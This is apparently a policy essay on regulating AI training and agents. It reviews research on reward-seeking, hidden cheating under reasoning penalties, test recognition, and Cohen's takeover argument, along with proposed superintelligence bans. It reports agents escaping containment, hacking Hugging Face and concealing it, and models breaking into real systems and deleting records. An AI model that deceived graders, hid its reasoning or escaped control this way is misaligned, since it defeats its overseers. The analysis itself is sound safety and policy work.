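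Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a way to measure a model's tendency to do what its grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model's behaviour does not depend on what the grader rewards, it should not become more dishonest after training on documents in which the grader rewards dishonesty.

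They applied this test to two versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of the same reinforcement learning run:

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had become much more sensitive to what the grader rewarded. It was not simply less honest, since it broke fewer promises than the earlier version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader over users or developers also tended to rise during training, though the increase varied from test to test. When the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other, the models' preference between them changed much less.

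Neither version had received safety training, so the models that people use may behave differently. The trend may also depend on details of OpenAI's training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Both o3 and Olmo 3 went through reinforcement learning with automatic graders, so knowing that a model was trained this way is not enough to predict whether it will become a reward-seeker.

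### How an unrewarded trait can spread

Some researchers hope to replace this collection of surprises with a general theory. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start from the observation that reinforcement learning works somewhat like natural selection, since answers that score well become more common. They derive an equation for what happens to any other trait along the way:

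ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

T is the average level of the trait, and ΔT is its change in one training step. Each possible answer has a score s for the trait, such as 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not. The multiplier ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to have higher multipliers than answers without it. The last term, in which E stands for an average, covers changes in an answer's score during training. It is zero for a trait like flattery, because a flattering answer is still flattering after the step. Biologists call this formula the Price equation.

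Suppose a model gives four kinds of answers to arithmetic questions, and the grader rewards only correctness. In one step, correct answers become 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely:

| Answer | Share before | Multiplier (ω) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
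| Wrong and plain | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

Flattery rises from 40% to 44% of answers, although answers are not graded on it. The covariance gives the same increase, since the average of ω × s (0.44) minus the average of s (0.40) is 0.04. Flattery increases because flattering answers were correct more often than plain ones at the start. If flattery and correctness had been unrelated, flattery would have stayed at 40%. It also could not have increased if the model had never flattered at the start.

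Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that solved arithmetic problems while a user suggested an answer. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely tracked how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model. But calculating the multipliers requires the model from both before and after each step, so the method can explain a change only after it happens. A developer could use it to monitor traits during training, as the researchers recommend, but an inspector could not use it to judge a reward before training begins.

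*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

Suppose, for example, that a developer can run only 10,000 practice attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a habit that suits only this task gets 10,000 chances to improve. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of tasks, each specialised habit gets only 100. A habit of working out what the grader will reward is useful in every task, so it could still improve over all 10,000.

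An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. This result assumes that reasoning about the grader helps the model on average, and that this skill carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay calls some of its assumptions unrealistic. A reader commented that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety may therefore favour general skills of every kind, most of which are desirable.

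Even if the prediction is right, it does not lead to a useful ban. Variety in the training tasks is a design feature that an inspector could check, but it is also what makes a general-purpose model useful, and nearly every harmless model would have it too.

### Forecasting traits before training

The results of training have sometimes surprised researchers, but they have also found ways to predict how training will change a model, and some of these work before training starts.

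The best known is the persona vector, from *Persona Vectors* by Chen and colleagues (2025). It is calculated from a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes text. To find the vector for flattery, the researchers ask a model the same questions with an instruction to flatter and again with an instruction to be candid. They then subtract the average activations for the candid answers from the average for the flattering ones. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same for a layer with two. If those two numbers averaged (3, 1) when the model flatters and (1, 1) when it is candid, the vector would be (2, 0), and training that raised the first number would probably make the model more flattering.

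Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models of seven and eight billion parameters on many datasets and studied flattery, malice and the tendency to invent facts. The further a model moved along the vector for a trait during fine-tuning, the more of that trait it tended to display afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. They could also estimate the change before training by comparing a dataset's answers with the answers the model would have given by itself. If the dataset's answers lay further along the vector for malice, training on them usually made the model more malicious. The method picked out harmful examples in real chat records, including some that another language model had judged acceptable.

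The method can therefore find problems that a reader of the data would miss, but it can miss others. Someone has to name a trait before looking for its vector, so a tendency nobody has thought of goes unmeasured. An average over a whole dataset could also hide the effect Clarke and colleagues found. Their clean examples came from the student's own starting model, so these examples should lie no further along the vector than the student's usual answers. Adding 100,000 of them to 5,000 poisoned ones would cut the average difference to about 1/21 of its former size, even as the backdoor became effective.

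Training can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and a willingness to accept correction. OpenAI describes the training data as realistic conversations in fields including health, education and law, where uncertainty or pressure makes it harder to behave well. The training also improved the models' results on independent tests. This resembles emergent misalignment in the opposite direction. It suggests that when training changes a model's behaviour in one area, behaviour elsewhere often changes in the same direction. Developers can use this to predict the direction of a change better than its size or limits. In the Anthropic experiment, for example, good behaviour in chats did not carry over to work as an agent.

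Emergent misalignment surprised researchers when it was first found, but they can now produce it on purpose and often suppress it by adding one sentence to the prompt. They also know that it depends on the apparent reason for a training example as well as the example's content. So the link between training and tendencies is far from random. But most of these predictions depend on the combination of starting model, data and prompts, while a ban would have to target a feature that is dangerous in almost any combination. Persona vectors suit a different kind of rule, one that requires developers to estimate how a dataset will affect a particular model and to investigate any bad forecast before training on it.

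### A ban on penalising written reasoning

Penalising a model for writing a plan to cheat in its reasoning comes closer than any other training practice to being a feature worth banning. Developers read what reasoning models write before they answer, usually with the help of another model, to look for signs of misbehaviour. When they see a plan to cheat, they may be tempted to penalise the model for writing it.

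*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts also apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

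One accidental run would be weak evidence by itself, but Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already seen the same pattern in a deliberate experiment (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). They penalised a model for reasoning about cheating on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped revealing its intentions. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by not cheating or by not writing about it, so the penalty can teach either behaviour.

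Of the four conditions for a feature-based ban, such a rule does worst on the first, that nearly all dangerous systems have the feature. The later version of o3 often stated in its reasoning that it was breaking a promise because of what the grader rewarded. The rule would do nothing about such open misbehaviour. It would help only with the narrower tendency to hide misbehaviour, which a model can have without any penalty. Google's starting figure of 11.2% already included unmentioned shortcuts. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in writing in 30% to 32% of cases but acted to please it in 39% to 42%.

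The second condition is that few harmless systems have the feature. Developers sometimes grade reasoning for innocent purposes. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language, because earlier versions had mixed several. A ban would have to distinguish penalties for the length or language of the reasoning from penalties for what it reveals. As with a rule on filtering data, however, mistakes would do less harm than in most bans, because a developer could comply without withdrawing the product. A company that does not want its customers to see ugly reasoning can have another model summarize it.

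The rule best meets the third condition, that an inspector can check for the feature. Training sets a model's weights, but programmers write the code that sends the model's output to a grader. An inspector can read this code and see whether the grader receives the reasoning, much as an inspector could once find a tit-for-tat instruction in a pricing program. This inspection works only if the developer hands over all the code for every stage of training. Google's accident shows that a company can break such a rule unknowingly, so the law would need to specify what a developer must do after discovering a mistake. One possible remedy, retraining a large model from an earlier version, could be very expensive.

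The fourth condition, that the feature stays informative once builders have a reason to avoid it, is the least certain. A developer who wanted clean-looking reasoning could fine-tune a model on examples with every suspicious thought removed, and no grader would see the reasoning. Penalising only the final answer may also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A broader rule could cover that kind of fine-tuning, but banning penalties on final answers would make it nearly impossible to train a model to behave well. Developers could also switch to models that reason more in activations and less in writing. These models would comply with the ban but leave less written reasoning to check for plans to cheat.

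## Could the law ban a whole class of agents?

If few training choices reliably produce a dangerous tendency, legislators could ban a whole class of systems instead. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose this for long-term planning agents. They argue that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable ones and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The lead author is the computer scientist Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who studied viruses. His co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

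The proposed ban covers only long-term planning agents that are "dangerously capable". A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time. An agent is dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources to train it that it might be able to escape human control.

### Why an agent might seize control of its reward

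In reinforcement learning, people control when the agent gets a reward, either directly or through a program they run, so they can also withhold it. An agent that maximises its reward over a long time may get more if nobody can withhold it.

Suppose an agent earns one point for each day its operators are satisfied, and they plan to replace it after 100 days. Its only chance to seize control of the system that awards the points comes on the first day. The attempt takes 50 days, during which it earns nothing. If it succeeds, it earns a point every day from then on, and if it fails, it never earns another. An agent that counts only the first 100 days can earn 100 points by obeying and at most 50 by rebelling, so it obeys. An agent that counts 1,000 days still earns only 100 points by obeying, but it earns 950 if it rebels successfully, so rebelling is the better choice if its chance of success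 is above about 10.5%.

Cohen worked out the argument more carefully in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, he listed its assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
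3. It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the source of its reward would bring it a high reward.
4. Experimenting with that source is not extremely costly.
5. Some course of action exists that the agent can expect to give it control of human infrastructure.

A cleaning robot illustrates the third assumption. If its reward comes from a camera that scores the floor, it could conclude that it is rewarded for a clean floor or for a high score. Both explanations fit all its experience, and it could find out which is right only by tampering with the camera. Cohen expects that an agent that had taken control would try to keep it. The chance of an interruption never falls to zero, so the agent could always use more energy to reduce it further, and he thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

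The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a trained system will pursue whatever would maximise its reward. A system can earn rewards without pursuing them, as the game-playing program did when it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Cohen accepts that people often don't behave like his agent, since many would refuse to enter a machine that supplied any experience they wanted, and he says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He replies that a learner will do better in a complicated world if it considers different possible sources of reward, so the most capable future reinforcement learners are likely to fit his assumption. Among current systems, the evidence of reward-seeking found in OpenAI's o3 did not reappear in Olmo 3.

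### Does the argument apply to language models?

Cohen called the language models of 2024 "a bit of a kind of unholy hybrid". They were technically reinforcement learners, because developers had trained them on human feedback, but most of their ability came from imitating human text. He considers pure imitators much safer, however capable they become. A model that imitates a mediocre chess player may have to understand the game better than the player does, but it still plays mediocre moves. He would therefore exempt systems that are essentially imitations of people from a ban.

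He also thought further training towards another objective could plausibly release the hidden ability. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, which is training of that kind. The exemption would now cover few of the leading commercial models, and his description of them as weak reinforcement learners is out of date.

Their training still differs from his example, because a language model usually gets its reward at the end of a task that lasts minutes or hours. If it cares only about that reward, it may tamper with the grader but has little reason to seek power that would outlast the task. Cohen has used this idea to design an agent he calls Boxed Myopic AI. It works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about reward received before the door opens. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect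 its reward. He concedes that the agent would be inconvenient for many businesses, because it can't interact frequently with the outside world.

A recent incident supports part of the argument. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find information that would help with their assignment. They tried to hide this, and acknowledged to each other that it went against their supervisors' instructions. Agents will evidently break rules to do well on a task, but the incident is much weaker evidence that they want lasting control, which the case for a ban depends on.

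### If a good test result means nothing

Cohen and colleagues' second premise is that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. If testers give the agent a real chance to escape, they may lose control of it. If the chance is fake, they have to deceive the agent, and an agent that recognises the test will behave well in order to be released. Researchers already have evidence that some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Cohen goes further and argues that years of successful tests on agents that cannot recognise a test would be no evidence about the first agent that can recognise one.

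This premise relies on the first, because an agent needs a motive to hide something as well as the ability. If training does not produce agents that want control, a good test result may be genuine. But the Hugging Face attack shows why testing is difficult. The exercise revealed a dangerous tendency but also caused a real break-in, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026).

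Some researchers hope to supervise strong agents with weaker ones instead. Cohen doubts that this would work for reinforcement learners, because an agent that had seized control of the rewards could also give its supervisors the maximum reward, which is more than people could offer them.

Cohen concludes that governments should ban these agents until someone can verify that they are safe. He thinks some possible ones would be "not only benign but magnificent" and accepts that the ban would stop harmless systems, but he says that society can't wait for a more exact boundary. His position is reasonable if the possible harm is extinction and the premises are at least plausible. However, the ban could last a very long time. If tests cannot establish safety, the proof has to come from theory, and Cohen says that researchers barely have a roadmap for finding it.

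### Can an inspector find a planning horizon?

In a simple reinforcement learner, such as a pricing program, the horizon is set by the discount factor δ, a number in the code. One point in every period is worth 1 / (1 − δ) points in total, which is 10 when δ is 0.9 and 1,000 when δ is 0.999. An inspector can read δ but also has to know how long a period lasts. A thousand periods take about 17 minutes if each lasts a second, and almost three years if each lasts a day.

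A language model's horizon is harder to find. An inspector can check how long the practice tasks were and when the reward arrived, but the finished model's horizon is a learned disposition and might be shorter or longer than its tasks required. Software around the model can also extend its horizon. Osogami describes how a separate controller can break a large task into parts and have a language model solve each one. A model that has practised only on one-hour tasks could therefore work towards a goal for months if the controller saves its notes and keeps restarting it.

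A legislator could define the horizon by the length of the longest training task. That rule would be easy to check, but a developer could easily avoid it by splitting a long task into short ones and passing notes between them. Defining the horizon by how far ahead the finished system plans would prevent this, but the inspector would then have to test the system's behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues think such tests cannot be relied on for the agents that matter most.

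The words "designed to" cause another difficulty, which also arises with the export control on "specially designed" intrusion software. A company could say that it designed its model to follow instructions, some of which happen to take a long time to carry out.

### Which agents would the ban cover?

Many useful systems already act with some independence. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) lists AI systems that pilot vehicles, make financial trades and regulate potentially dangerous industrial processes. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, with image classifiers at the low end and systems that pursue goals over long periods at the high end. Cohen's two-part definition would sort some typical cases roughly as follows:

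| System | Designed for long-term planning? | Enough training resources to be dangerous? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that schedules a factory's production for a year | Yes | No | No |
| Very large model trained only to imitate human writing | No | Yes | No |
| Large model trained by reinforcement learning to answer short questions | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Large model trained by reinforcement learning to complete week-long software projects | Probably | Yes | Probably |

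The last row describes the kind of product that AI companies are competing to build. The resource limit determines how many such products the ban would remove. Cohen would have experts list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate the computation and training methods that could produce them. In 2024 he suggested only that the safe level might be 10 to the "20 something" operations, or perhaps "10 to the 30 something". A limit of 10^26 would cover many of the strongest coding agents, while a limit of 10^30 would probably cover nothing that exists.

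Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for this ban, because there is no confirmed example of an agent that would take over if it could. Requiring both features should still produce fewer false alarms than a compute threshold alone, since it exempts large imitators. The proposal also includes reporting duties and controls on production, according to Cohen and colleagues' abstract. For other countries, Cohen suggests treaties or restrictions on access to the necessary hardware.

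### Drawing the class differently

Osogami agrees that such agents could be catastrophic but would regulate how long they act without human involvement. He would have developers first exclude any single action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining risk is that many harmless actions add up to a harmful result. In the simplest version of his rule, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions, it must stop or consult a person. The developer would submit the list of permitted actions, the limit and the evidence to a regulator.

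An inspector could check a counter in the software far more easily than a planning horizon, but it would be difficult to show that the permitted sequences of actions are safe. An agent with 20 possible actions at each step has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten, so nobody could test them all. Osogami warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a chosen date, so a good record for shorter sequences would prove little. The count also depends on the definition of a single action, since starting a program that sends a thousand emails could be one action or a thousand. Osogami would count only actions with effects outside the agent, and leaves open how to handle separate agents that end up working together by chance. He intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, and it could do that even if the evidence of safety were imperfect.

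Bengio has since proposed building systems that are not agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that develops explanations of what it observes and answers questions with probabilities, without goals of its own. A law could ban advanced agents and allow such systems. But a simple program could make a good predictor part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, then carrying out that action. The law would therefore have to cover the program as well as the model. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a safer combination, in which the predictor blocks another agent's actions when their predicted probability of harm is too high.

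In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes the strictest rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he thinks are the most dangerous. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be brilliant at only that task, so neither would face those rules. This approach would restrict fewer useful programs than a ban on all capable planners. But it could miss a narrow system that is very good at hacking, and someone would have to measure how much of each property a system has. Aguirre would also add caps on the computation used to train and run AI, which are easier to enforce.

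### The Sanders-Casar bill

Lawmakers have mostly defined systems by what they can do rather than how they plan. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) links the American and British bills of September 2026 to fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence as either a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks, or a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill itself refers to "most" domains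 or tasks, which is narrower than "a broad range".

The wording on easy modification prevents a developer from complying by putting a filter on a superintelligent model or skipping the last step of its training. It also makes the developer responsible for what others could add. As with the EU's "significant technical modification", the legal result may depend on how much work a modification takes.

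A separate, broader prohibition would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

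Reason objects that this would outlaw AI already in use. According to the sponsors' own press release, today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. The objection is strong. For example, a model that can play a bluffing game has some capacity to deceive, whether or not it tends to deceive its users. A ban on that capacity would cover honest and dishonest models alike, so the capacity's likelihood ratio among advanced models would be close to 1.

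The sponsors could reply that current models are dangerous enough to justify this. Their summary also provides for a new federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden capability. That might be feasible for hazardous biological facts, but it is much less feasible for deception or AI research, which draw on the same general skills as writing and programming. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs.

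Individuals who violate the Act could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason reports that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) notes that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence, told Roll Call that it would prefer "a more measured approach".

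### A bill that defines scheming without banning it

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, defines superintelligence more narrowly. A system must have all three of these traits, or be easy to modify so that it does: it works autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The first two traits resemble Aguirre's combination.

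The bill also defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities or trying to avoid shutdown. This comes closer to describing a disposition than anything in the Sanders-Casar list. The definition of "loss-of-control scenario" is far looser, since it includes any case where a system acts against its instructions, such as a chatbot answering in English when asked for French.

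Such breadth would be absurd in a criminal offence, but it does little harm here because the definitions only guide the testing programme that developers above the bill's compute threshold would have to join. The Department of Energy would collect data on how likely scheming and loss of control are and recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, so legislators would have evidence before deciding what to prohibit. If Cohen is right about testing, though, the results would be least reliable for the most dangerous systems. Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor of the bill in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026).

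### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 that defines superintelligence by its effect on the state. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the same definition from the introduced bill and notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

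Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft relies on warning signs. It lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Anyone who develops superintelligence intentionally or recklessly could be imprisoned for life. If a developer's work has materially improved a precursor skill, courts would presume that it created a substantial risk of superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or acted unreasonably.

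The draft then returns to design features by requiring the government to prescribe precautions, including filtering training data and making sure that rewards do not reinforce the precursor skills. Developers would also have to manage other abilities that could carry over to those skills. Before imposing the precautions, ministers would have to publish evidence that each would work, and then review that evidence at least every six months. This is a sensible way to keep rules from going out of date, although six months may be too short to gather good evidence.

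Claude Opus 5 was far better at writing exploits than its predecessor, even though Anthropic had avoided training it for this. That would probably count as a material improvement in hacking. Anthropic could cite its choice of training tasks in its defence, but prosecutors could reply that anyone who trains a model to program well should expect it to hack better. The provision on abilities that carry over seems to cover this case, and if applied strictly, it would restrict ordinary training in programming.

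The draft also bans intentional work on automated AI research, with the same maximum penalties as for superintelligence. The ban applies when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company could therefore comply by having people approve each stage, which is close to Osogami's rule. An inspector could check the approval records, but could not easily tell whether the person who signed them had understood the plan.

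### What could a developer know before training?

| Rule | What the developer can determine before training |
|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues' ban | The training resources and stated purpose, but not how far ahead the finished model will plan |
| Osogami's limit on autonomy | Little about safe limits, though the developer can set a cap before release |
| Sanders-Casar pause on advanced AI | Whether training will reach 10^25 operations |
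| Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence and precursors | Only a forecast of what the model will be able to do |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing duty | Whether training will exceed 10^26 operations |
| ControlAI's draft | Whether it has followed the prescribed precautions, but not whether a precursor skill will improve |

Companies face the least uncertainty where the Sanders-Casar ban is broadest. A company whose current model can already automate research knows that a larger successor almost certainly will too, so it has fair warning, but it has hardly any way to comply except to stop building such models. A company training a smaller or more specialised model will find it harder to predict whether the model can automate research, because skills at that level may depend on details of training and even on the random seed.

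Developers can reduce this uncertainty by testing a model at intervals during training and stopping when a forbidden skill begins to appear. But under a ban on possession, the partly trained model might already be illegal by the time they detect the skill. ControlAI's draft therefore requires the government to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not deter developers who took the prescribed precautions from reporting an accidental result. The scheme would encourage developers to look for dangerous skills, which they would have reason to avoid if every discovery were punished. It would help less with hidden dispositions, because developers can report only what their tests reveal.

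## Can testing the finished system replace a list of banned features?

Regulators who cannot predict a model's tendencies from its design could test it after training, either by running it and observing its behaviour or by examining the numbers inside it. Similar approaches work fairly well for simpler software. Regret audits evaluate a pricing program using the prices it sets, and behavioural rules kept detecting malware after a static classifier had become outdated. A language model is harder to judge because it accepts almost any input and its worst behaviour may be very rare.

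### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tester tries a model on n inputs, chosen independently from the kind that users will send, and sees no failures. If the model really fails at a rate p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean record 5% of the time. For large n, this works out at:

p ≈ 3 / n

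After 10,000 clean tests, the model could therefore still fail in up to 0.03% of uses, or 3,000 times in 10 million, though the true number may be zero. To lower that limit to one failure in 10 million uses, the tester would need 30 million clean tests. A developer might manage that many for short chats, but not for tasks that take an agent all day.

The remaining doubt matters more when the failure does more harm. An agent that deletes 3,000 companies' records does far more harm than a chatbot that answers in the wrong language 3,000 times. The formula also doesn't account for users doing things that the testers never tried.

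### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A test normally records only whether the model failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also estimate the probability that the model will give a harmful answer each time it receives a particular query. A model may refuse a request on every attempt in a test and still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying the next time.

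The largest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way as people send more queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−4. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The researchers assume that it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 would then have an exponent of about 2.7, which is a probability of 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have a probability of 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

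One study used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful to a developer deciding where to add safeguards, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a legal limit. The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. Testers also have to name a behaviour before they can measure its probability.

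Researchers at OpenAI have worked to make test queries more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies and compared the rates with those in real use after release.

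Across three releases of GPT-5 models, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. For the kinds of harmful content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that no rate had changed since the previous model.

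The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2. They mostly blame differences between the simulated and real software, which they think they can fix. But a more accurate simulation could still miss rare failures. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

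A regulator could still make good use of such forecasts by requiring developers to publish them before release and the actual rates afterwards. Outsiders could make rougher forecasts themselves. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts' average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### When a model recognises the test

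All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Many models can distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. The rate for their simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

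*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) compared 12 models on a wider mix of tests and real conversations. It measured the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best, so the problem of models recognizing tests is likely to grow.

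A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied 18% of the time. Telling the models in the prompt that a grader would assess the answer lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. The models seem to have become more careful whenever the prompt suggested that the answer mattered, not only when it mentioned a grader. Most of them were small, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

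*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an official assessment, an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

It may be impossible to stop models from recognising some tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes situations where people probably don't use these models yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test. If the same situations later occur in real use, the model might suspect a test there too, and its earlier behaviour would still be a fair guide. This holds only if the real situation looks as artificial to the model as the test did.

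*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes how one test record can fit several policies that differ sharply outside the test. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same clean record. Cohen and colleagues argue that no test could safely clear a sufficiently capable planning agent. Current evidence doesn't support so strong a claim about today's models, which often misbehave in tests even when they recognise that they are being tested, but it is a reason to give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one.

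### Tendencies that came to light late

Testers can also miss a common tendency because they never create the situation that triggers it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives a harmless example. Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its offices, and Claude lost money. Months later, with improved models and oversight tools, it did much better. When the same system then moved to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

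In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four far more serious incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be offline. One model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

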